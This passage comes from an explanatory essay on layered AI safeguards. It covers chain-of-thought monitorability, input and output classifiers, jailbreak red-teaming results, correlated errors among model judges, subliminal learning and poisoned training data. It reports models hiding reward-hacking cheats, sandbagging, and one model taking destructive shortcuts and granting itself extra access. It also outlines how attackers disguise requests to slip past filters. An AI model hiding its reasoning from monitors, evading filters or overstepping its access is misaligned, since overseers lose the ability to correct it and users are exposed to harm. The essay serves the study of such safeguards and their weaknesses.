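The test results have a different limitation. If the model mentioned a wish for power that its developers would not want it to have in one of every thousand affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only there, the model could learn to leave out those remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning. The monitorability score would not change. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons. The reviewer puts the chance that training suppressed this sort of remark at perhaps 3%.

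OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than had been affected in any released model, and the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling evidence about those properties. But rare admissions of bad motives might respond to training at a different speed, and nobody had tested them.

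Even in the bad scenario, a monitor would probably still catch a damaging action about as well as before while the model was planning it. The company would mainly have lost evidence about the model's inclinations, and so a chance to learn that its safety training had failed. This loss is narrower than in the invented example, where the monitor stopped catching the cheating.

Readers' confidence in the conclusion should also depend on how much they trust OpenAI. The reviewer found the case reasonable if the unpublished details support it, but "absolutely not convincing" if the company picked its evidence to persuade.

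Redwood Research thinks that spillover from training on answers, or habits inherited from earlier models' transcripts, could easily matter more than small accidental exposures, and warns against putting too much effort into preventing those exposures alone. In Redwood Research's earlier piece, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, and that accidental exposure is not the main reason. He suspects that Anthropic's models don't separate their reasoning clearly from their answers, so training pressure on one also affects the other.

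### Measuring monitorability

The test results in that dispute come from a suite that OpenAI published in December 2025. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. This depends on both the monitor and the model, since a better monitor can infer more from the same text and some models write text that reveals less. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds, across 24 environments.

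- Intervention tests change something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change altered the model's behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with only a few valid routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that needs a certain theorem. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to say which one the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the researchers can verify separately, such as cheating on a coding task that is impossible to do honestly. The monitor has to predict it.

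OpenAI scores the results with g-mean², which in its basic form multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor therefore can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. If the monitor in the invented example never raised a false alarm, its score would fall from 0.95 before the penalty to zero afterwards. The reviewer at Redwood read the full paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, and had no major objection to the measure.

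In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Monitorability was weaker in some cases, and very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI also tracked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps, then changed little. This is encouraging for ordinary training, in which the score depends on results, though two runs are a small sample and larger ones could turn out differently. The runs provide very little evidence about what would happen if training penalised the reasoning itself.

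Another experiment compared models whose initial training used different amounts of computing power, with the largest amount up to about 100 times the smallest. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor because it writes out more of its thinking. OpenAI calls the extra computation a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so part of the pattern may be due to chance.

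Follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" also helped. They led models to reveal more, but mostly in the reasoning they wrote before replying, so the replies alone helped less.

These evaluations need examples of misbehaviour, and OpenAI notes that better-behaved models supply fewer of them, which complicates efforts to spot obfuscation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. Late in a training run, the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, but monitorability seemed to fall, as it would if the model were hiding its sandbagging. The researchers had run each problem 30 times with a change meant to induce sandbagging and 30 times without it, and kept every problem on which the change seemed to have an effect. When the change has no real effect, chance alone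 makes about half the problems appear to show one, so the monitor was penalised for missing sandbagging that had not happened.

Guan and colleagues fixed this by choosing the problems with 60% of the runs and computing the score from the other 40%, so that the same chance fluctuation could not affect both steps. This removed the false alarm, but from about step 600 of training onwards, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, too few for a reliable score.

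OpenAI now promises to report monitorability results when it releases leading reasoning models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026) describes a companion measure that tests whether a model can deliberately steer its chain of thought when asked. Nearly all models score low, which is welcome because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request would presumably find it hard to keep a secret out of it.

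### The case for supervising the reasoning anyway

Some of the researchers most worried about losing the monitor oppose an absolute ban on training a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though "far from clear", that such training could substantially improve the model's behaviour. The training might lead the model to reason more safely, and it could help on tasks where the final answer is so hard to check that judging the steps is the only practical form of supervision. If it made a model dramatically better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, they say, a developer might reasonably accept the loss in monitoring.

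In the invented example, 5 of the 100 cheats got past the monitor before the penalty. If training on the reasoning cut the number of cheats to 10, the monitor could miss up to half of them before the developer was worse off. If 60 remained, it could miss only about 8%. But if nobody plans to run the monitor once the model is in use, only the total number of cheats matters, so even a drop to 60 is an improvement.

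The outcome also depends on what else the training rewards. The 5 hidden cheats spread because they earned full marks for finishing the task. When staff saw Mythos Preview taking destructive shortcuts and giving itself extra access during early internal use, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour but gave no reward for getting the job done. On these tasks, a hidden shortcut earns no more than an honest attempt, so the model has little incentive to find a more covert one. Anthropic designed the tasks without repeatedly checking them against its evaluations, and it attributes any later improvement in similar real work to the model generalising from them.

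This approach suits behaviour that a developer wants to stop. It is harder to apply to reward hacking on difficult coding problems, because the model must be rewarded for solving them or it won't learn how. The developer still needs to know how many cheats remain after training, but can't get that number from a monitor whose flags the model was trained to reduce. It has to come from another source, such as people reading a random sample of the code or a monitor that wasn't used in training.

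## Filters that change the attacks other layers face

A filter can make the next layer miss a larger share of harmful requests, without altering that layer, by changing which requests reach it. This happens partly through selection, because the filter stops the easy cases and the ones that remain are harder on average, and partly through adaptation, because attackers respond to the filter by changing what they send. Selection alone makes the combined layers less effective than multiplying their individual miss rates would suggest, but only adaptation can let more harmful requests through than before the filter was added.

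### A filter in front of a reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 1,000 harmful requests a month, of which 900 are plainly worded and 100 are disguised. A reviewer, either a person or a second model, stops 90% of the plain requests and 30% of the disguised ones. The reviewer misses 90 plain requests and 70 disguised ones, or 160 in total, and catches 84%.

The company then puts an automatic filter in front of the reviewer. The filter stops 95% of plain requests and 20% of disguised ones, so on its own it would miss 125 requests a month. The company multiplies the filter's 12.5% miss rate by the reviewer's 16% and expects 2% of requests, or 20 a month, to get past both layers.

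On average, 60.5 requests get past both layers. The filter lets through 45 plain requests and 80 disguised ones. The reviewer is exactly as good at catching each kind as before, and misses 4.5 of the plain ones and 56 of the disguised ones. The total is three times the predicted leakage. Developers can also use this ratio of actual to predicted leakage to look for interactions before release. Within each kind of request, the two layers fail independently. Their failures are correlated overall only because both layers are worse at catching disguised requests.

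The reviewer now stops 64.5 of the 125 requests that arrive, so the catch rate has fallen from 84% to 52%. Without the reviewer, leakage would rise from 60.5 to 125, but a manager who looks only at the catch rate might conclude that the reviewer has become careless or is no longer worth paying for.

The filter also changes which improvements are worth making. Before the filter was added, a reviewer who learned to catch every plain request would have prevented 90 leaks a month. Now the same improvement would prevent 4.5, while raising the catch rate on disguised requests from 30% to 40% would prevent 8. If the company keeps training its reviewers on typical harmful requests, it is mostly preparing them for cases that the filter has already removed.

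### When attackers change what they send

So far the filter is a clear success, since leakage fell from 160 to 60.5. But it stops plain requests far more often than disguised ones. Plain requests now succeed 0.5% of the time, down from 10%, while disguised requests still succeed 56% of the time, down from 70%.

An attacker who can keep trying used to need about 10 plain requests or 1.4 disguised ones for one success, and now needs about 200 plain requests or 1.8 disguised ones. Disguising a request used to be worthwhile only if it took less than 7 times the effort of asking plainly, but now it is worthwhile at up to 112 times the effort.

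| Share of requests in disguise | Leakage with the reviewer alone | Leakage with filter and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160 | 60.5 |
| 28% | 268 | 160 |
| 50% | 400 | 282.5 |
| 100% | 700 | 560 |

If the filter leads attackers to disguise more than about 28% of their requests, the two layers together let more attacks through than the reviewer alone did before. This effect appears in the miss rates of the four-term formula rather than in changed demand.

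The company could easily miss this harm. In every row of the table, the filter and reviewer together let through less than the reviewer alone. An engineer who replays this month's attacks with the filter off will therefore always find that the filter helps, even if installing it did harm. To detect the harm, the engineer would need to compare against the attacks that people would have sent if the filter had never existed.

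Removing the filter may not undo the harm either. If half of all requests are now disguised and attackers keep using what they have learned, removing the filter raises leakage from 282.5 to 400, so the company may be right to keep it even if adding it was a mistake.

### What Anthropic's classifiers stopped

The best public evidence on how real attackers respond to filters comes from developers who paid people to attack theirs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

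The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal one works on most of the harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one, so a single good answer would be of little use.

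In the first test, 183 active participants, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a guarded prototype model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the guarded model refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration in February 2025. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight levels within six days, after participants had together spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary by Anthropic, reports one universal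 jailbreak from the company's bounty programme.

The 4.4% is the share of prepared attacks that work, and six days is how long determined people need to find an attack that works. The time matters more once attackers adapt, because they can reuse and share a successful disguise.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random tenth of the prompts from the first test against different combinations of layers. A model without safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training lowered this only to about 14%, adding the input filter brought it to 2%, and adding the output filter brought it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low, probably because participants had altered their questions so much that even a model without safety training often gave them little useful information.

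Safety training prevented only an eighth of the harmful answers, but this figure probably understates its value. The participants knew the system had filters and wrote their prompts to get past them, so the sample probably contained few of the blunt requests that safety training handles best. It is impossible to tell from the experiment how much the participants adapted, because nobody recorded what the same people would have written if the model had had no filters.

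It does show what attackers target when the filters are strong. The highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the automatic grading of answers, and many of those answers were much less useful than their scores implied. One apparent complete success came from a software fault that kept sending text to the user for a short time after the output filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers tend to target a system's weakest component. In these cases, the weak points were the automatic grading and the software that sent text to the user, neither of which would normally be counted as a safeguard layer.

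### Judging the request and the answer together

Anthropic's first filters also had a weakness that neither could have fixed alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless. The harm was clear only when the two were read together, and neither filter read both.

Anthropic's researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. Attackers then found serious weaknesses at less than half the previous rate, though some of the improvement may have come from the new classifier being larger than the old output filter. The new classifier also made the system 50% more expensive.

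To save money, they then split the work into two stages. A small classifier reads everything and sends the suspicious part, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier for a decision. In the invented example, the reviewer receives what the filter let through, but here the second stage receives only what the first stage flagged, so anything the first stage misses goes straight to the user. If the company in the example arranged its filter and reviewer this way, they would leak 224.5 requests a month instead of 60.5, which is more than the reviewer would leak alone.

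Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by making the first stage very sensitive, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in their own test data. This sensitivity also causes many false alarms, but they do little harm because the second stage can clear them before the user gets a refusal.

In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and takes very little computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and its score also counts towards the final decision. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%. During a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

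| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Cost (separate filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. They found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, but that is too little data to establish that this version is the strongest of the four. At the separate filters' rate, the same number of attempts would have revealed between three and four weaknesses on average, and chance would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading both sides together is stronger, because the three systems that do so had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared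 with 13 in 695,000 for the separate filters.

The results also depend on who is attacking. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the two-stage version without the probe. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that attackers with more expertise, working outside the programme, found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

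### Hours and dollars to defeat a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For questions about biological misuse, the experts found a universal jailbreak for the first model in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second model took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The Institute credits this kind of progress to extra layers, including safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. At the time of the report, however, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

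Protection also varies within a single model. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who works on these attacks at the Institute, described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had put most of its effort into preventing biological misuse, so the longer time is not a good measure of the model's other safeguards.

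A more recent figure is similar. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute needed six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against malicious hacking. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the final version worked.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates costs in dollars instead. It used software to combine known attack methods automatically and calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak this way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards across every kind of harm tested cost $58. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

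That estimate covers a low-effort attacker who uses the kit unmodified. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours, according to the security firm Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about. Recombining known methods no longer seems worthwhile against strong filters, but experts who can invent new methods still get through.

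Other tests support the same conclusion. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the two models stopped nearly all attacks that relied on a fixed disguise, and that most of the successful attacks adjusted to the model's replies. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered pipeline from open models and tested it on a set of dangerous questions. An attack aimed at the pipeline's layers succeeded 71% of the time, while conventional attacks never succeeded.

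None of these results measures the share of real attackers who change their behaviour because of a filter, which is the adaptation in the invented example. The nearest evidence is Davies's remark that over two years, each time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. But attacking models is his team's job, so their experience shows that adaptation is possible without showing how many ordinary wrongdoers would bother.

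Adaptation also complicates comparisons between an old model and its replacement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Those earlier models refuse fewer of the prompts than Astra does, and OpenAI warns that their scores don't represent real traffic. Astra's score also needs careful interpretation, because attackers will now write prompts to defeat Astra. OpenAI partly allows for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. In a separate test, attackers adjust to the model's answers, and Astra passes only if it withstands all of a given number of attempts.

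### What disguise costs the attacker

A filter can still help after attackers adapt to it if the disguises they use make the model's answers less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, both undisguised and with each of two disguises that had worked against the old filters. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. Guessing would score 25% because each question has four possible answers, so the first disguise removed most of the model's value to an attacker.

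If a disguised answer in the invented example is worth half as much as a plain one, attackers have to disguise about 44% of their requests, rather than 28%, before the filter does harm. This margin is substantial but may not last. The UK AI Security Institute says its universal jailbreaks produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, and Penligent reports that the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks also seemed to leave performance intact. Attackers can also choose among disguises and will keep those that degrade answers least. Cunningham and colleagues expect this, and see the large gap between their two disguises as a warning.

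Some attackers will give up, but this helps little unless they would otherwise have learned to disguise their requests. Once both layers are in place, the 900 plain requests in the example produce only 4.5 leaks a month, so stopping them prevents few leaks. But if about one in five of the senders learns to disguise requests, leakage returns to 160 a month, even if everyone else quits.

FAR.AI doubts that many attackers give up after a refusal. It expects most to try other models until they find a weak one, lose interest in the most serious harms, or draw the attention of security staff. An attacker who switches from Claude Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 is no longer using Anthropic's model but may be about as dangerous as before. A developer that measures leakage only from its own model will count the switch as a success.

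The most persuasive reply is that failed attempts leave evidence the company can act on. Suppose it closes an account at the fifth blocked request. An attacker who has one account, needs ten answers and disguises every request would get all ten 58% of the time against the reviewer alone, but only 19% of the time against both layers. The filter stops only a fifth of disguised requests, but someone who needs many answers has to get past it many times. The same attacker could still get one or two answers fairly easily, so the protection is much better against long projects, such as making a weapon, than against harms that need only one answer.

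OpenAI already uses account histories in this way. It says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that for accounts it considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of hacking requests and the monitoring systems use more context. A flag from one layer therefore makes other layers stricter with the same user, which could outweigh a good deal of adaptation by attackers.

The 19% figure applies only if the attacker can't open another account or perfect the disguise elsewhere first. With ten accounts, each allowed five blocked requests, the attacker would very probably get all ten answers. To benefit from the trail of blocked requests, the company has to link accounts that belong to the same person and record the filter's blocks against the user instead of just returning a refusal.

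## Layers built on the same base model

Two safeguard layers built from the same base model tend to miss the same harmful cases, so the second adds less protection than its own test results suggest. If any layer can block a request on its own, this overlap can at worst make the second layer useless. But the stack can get weaker if the layers share a bad update or contaminated dataset that damages all of them.

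### How layers come to share blind spots

Suppose a certain investment scheme is a fraud, but a base model's training documents almost always describe it as legitimate. A developer trains one copy of the model into a chatbot that refuses to help with crime and another into an input classifier, then uses the chatbot with different instructions as a monitor. All three layers learned the same mistake from those documents, so when a user asks for a brochure to sell the scheme, the classifier labels the request harmless, the chatbot writes the brochure, and the monitor reads the chatbot's reasoning and finds nothing to flag.

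Later training can create shared blind spots too. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learned from examples that a language model generated, and a developer could reuse such examples in the main model's safety training. Neither layer would then be trained on tricks missing from the examples. A developer could also build a monitor that is cheap to run through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, but the small model also learns the large one's errors.

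### The arithmetic of shared difficulty

The filter and the reviewer in the earlier example were both bad at catching disguised requests, and that shared weakness alone tripled the predicted leakage. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the general rule in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is used.

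For each input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the share of all the programmers who might have had the job whose program would fail on *x*. For safeguards, the equivalent population is every layer that the developer's process might have produced. If the developer draws two layers from it at random, both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives:

p = average of θ

P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

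The variance, Var(θ), measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Having separate teams build the layers isn't enough to make their failures independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

Suppose the probability θ that a layer misses a harmful input is 0.01 for 90% of these inputs and 0.5 for the other 10%. A single layer then misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9%, of them. Squaring that rate predicts that two layers will both miss 0.35%, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.25, which is about 2.5%, or seven times as much. Nearly all of these joint failures involve inputs with a θ of 0.5, so a third layer only halves the rate, to 1.25%, while multiplying the three layers' miss rates predicts 0.02%.

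The result is an average over all pairs of layers the process might produce, so a particular pair can do better or worse.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance, which measures how far the two methods find the same inputs difficult:

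P(both fail) = p(A) × p(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

A covariance can be negative. If layer B in the example finds a completely different 10% of inputs difficult, both layers miss only about 0.11% of inputs in common, a third of what independence predicts. If half of B's difficult inputs are also difficult for A, the figure is 1.3%, nearly four times the independent prediction. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes, Eckhardt and Lee's original result is the worst case in this wider model. Developers can therefore expect using different methods to help, but they can't use the formula to identify which methods have different weak spots.

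Measuring the covariance becomes impractical for very reliable layers. If two layers each miss one harmful case in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss about one case in a million. To be reasonably confident that the joint miss rate is no higher than that, a developer would need about three million harmful test cases without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments on safety-critical software can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

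### Programs written separately

Nancy Leveson, the critic of the Swiss cheese model, had tested in the 1980s whether separately written programs fail independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. The programs controlled a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a shared set could have filtered out faults the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

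Of the 27 programs, six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and all were right at least 99% of the time. But in some cases as many as eight failed together. Even if every program had failed 1% of the time, the chance of eight failing together anywhere in the million cases would have been only about one in 5,000 if the failures were independent. In a questionnaire, the students also gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as the theory of shared difficulty predicts.

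Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to agents built on 23 models, working in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

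Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and one mistake was common among the other 21. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the faulty programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

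Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every trio of programs and found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. About two thirds of the trios never failed. The rest averaged roughly 416 failures each, which suggests that two of their three members usually shared the circle mistake and so outvoted the third.

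### Language models that err together

Language models from different companies also share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

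Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the six leading models tested, judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Using a monitor from another company may therefore add very little independence.

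The correlation shows how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed.

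Some of this overlap may come from wrong official answers to the test questions. When an official answer is wrong, every good judge will seem to make the same error, and this matters most for very accurate judges because they make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues showed that random labelling errors barely change the correlation among their weaker judges, but that doesn't show the same is true of the strongest. Results from comparing sentences also may not carry over to catching weapons requests. The closest evidence is the study's second dataset, on the safety of answers, where the correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok was even higher, at 0.60.

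Overlap also makes a model a lenient judge of its relatives. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. A CAPA score of 0 therefore means the models are no more similar than their accuracy explains, and a higher score means they make more of the same mistakes.

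Goel and colleagues found that all nine judge models they studied gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. Yet when the questions were multiple choice, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

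Sharing a base model can hide a safeguard's weakness from the people testing it. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. If a developer uses a related model to label the test cases for a new monitor, the labels will be wrong on many of the cases the monitor misses, and its measured miss rate will be too low.

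### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with the same base can share preferences as well as errors. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from data unrelated to those preferences, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

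Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. In that case, a training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also tends to make the student's other behaviour more like the teacher's. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Follow-up studies disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained a whole model, though a very small one. They also got it between models with different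 starting weights, training data and architecture, so a shared base is not strictly necessary.

A shared base model made a large difference. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any comparison run, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of runs exceeded every comparison run, and the typical increase among those was less than one percentage point.

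*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour the developer doesn't want. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that when researchers train a chain of models, each on the previous one's output, a trait that reaches the first student fades only slowly. A developer who trains a monitor on the main model's output therefore can't rule out a shared trait by reading the training data. None of these studies shows a monitor losing the ability to detect a particular kind of misbehaviour this way, so the risk to safeguards is plausible but not demonstrated.

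### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for overlap one level higher, among the techniques that developers use or propose for making models safe in the first place. They compared seven:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kinds they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
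- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and change the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one.

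They then asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. Developers might refuse to accept the expense or the loss of performance. AI might become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour. AI systems might collude. Narrow training, for instance on insecure code, might make a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging work might be about as hard as doing it. Training for good behaviour might generalise to new situations in dangerous ways.

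| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
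| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the technique may fail under that condition. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, so adding one to the other doesn't protect against any additional condition. According to Dung and Mai, the first three rows are similar because all three techniques fine-tune a pretrained model. Debate and representation engineering share only one definite weakness, bad generalisation, which makes them an attractive pair if developers can get them to work together.

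The table records the judgement of two researchers, who call it exploratory and ran no experiments. Each entry stands for a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could be 2% or 90%. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition without failing on the same models or tasks. A few entries don't match the accompanying text, which calls Scientist AI vulnerable to extreme capability and suggests that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. The comparison also leaves out monitors and other checks on a finished model, so a developer can't use it to judge how much a monitor overlaps with the model's safety training. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed combination.

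### When a shared cause damages every layer

In all the cases so far, the layers were weak in the same places from the start. A common-cause failure is different, because a single event makes several working layers fail. Reliability engineers often estimate the risk with the beta-factor model, where β is the share of each layer's failures that come from a cause affecting both layers:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

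If two layers each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a common cause, both fail about 0.11% of the time, which is 11 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the common cause, so halving each layer's failure rate only about halves the joint rate, whereas it would cut the rate to a quarter if the failures were independent.

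Adding a layer can do harm when a common cause makes both the new layer and an existing one fail. Suppose a company's main model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. The company adds a classifier that stops 70 of the remaining 100, so 30 get through. It collected a large set of labelled requests to train the classifier and, because the data was available, also used it to refresh the main model's safety training. But someone had planted examples in the data that label any request containing a certain phrase as harmless, so both layers now accept harmful requests that contain it.

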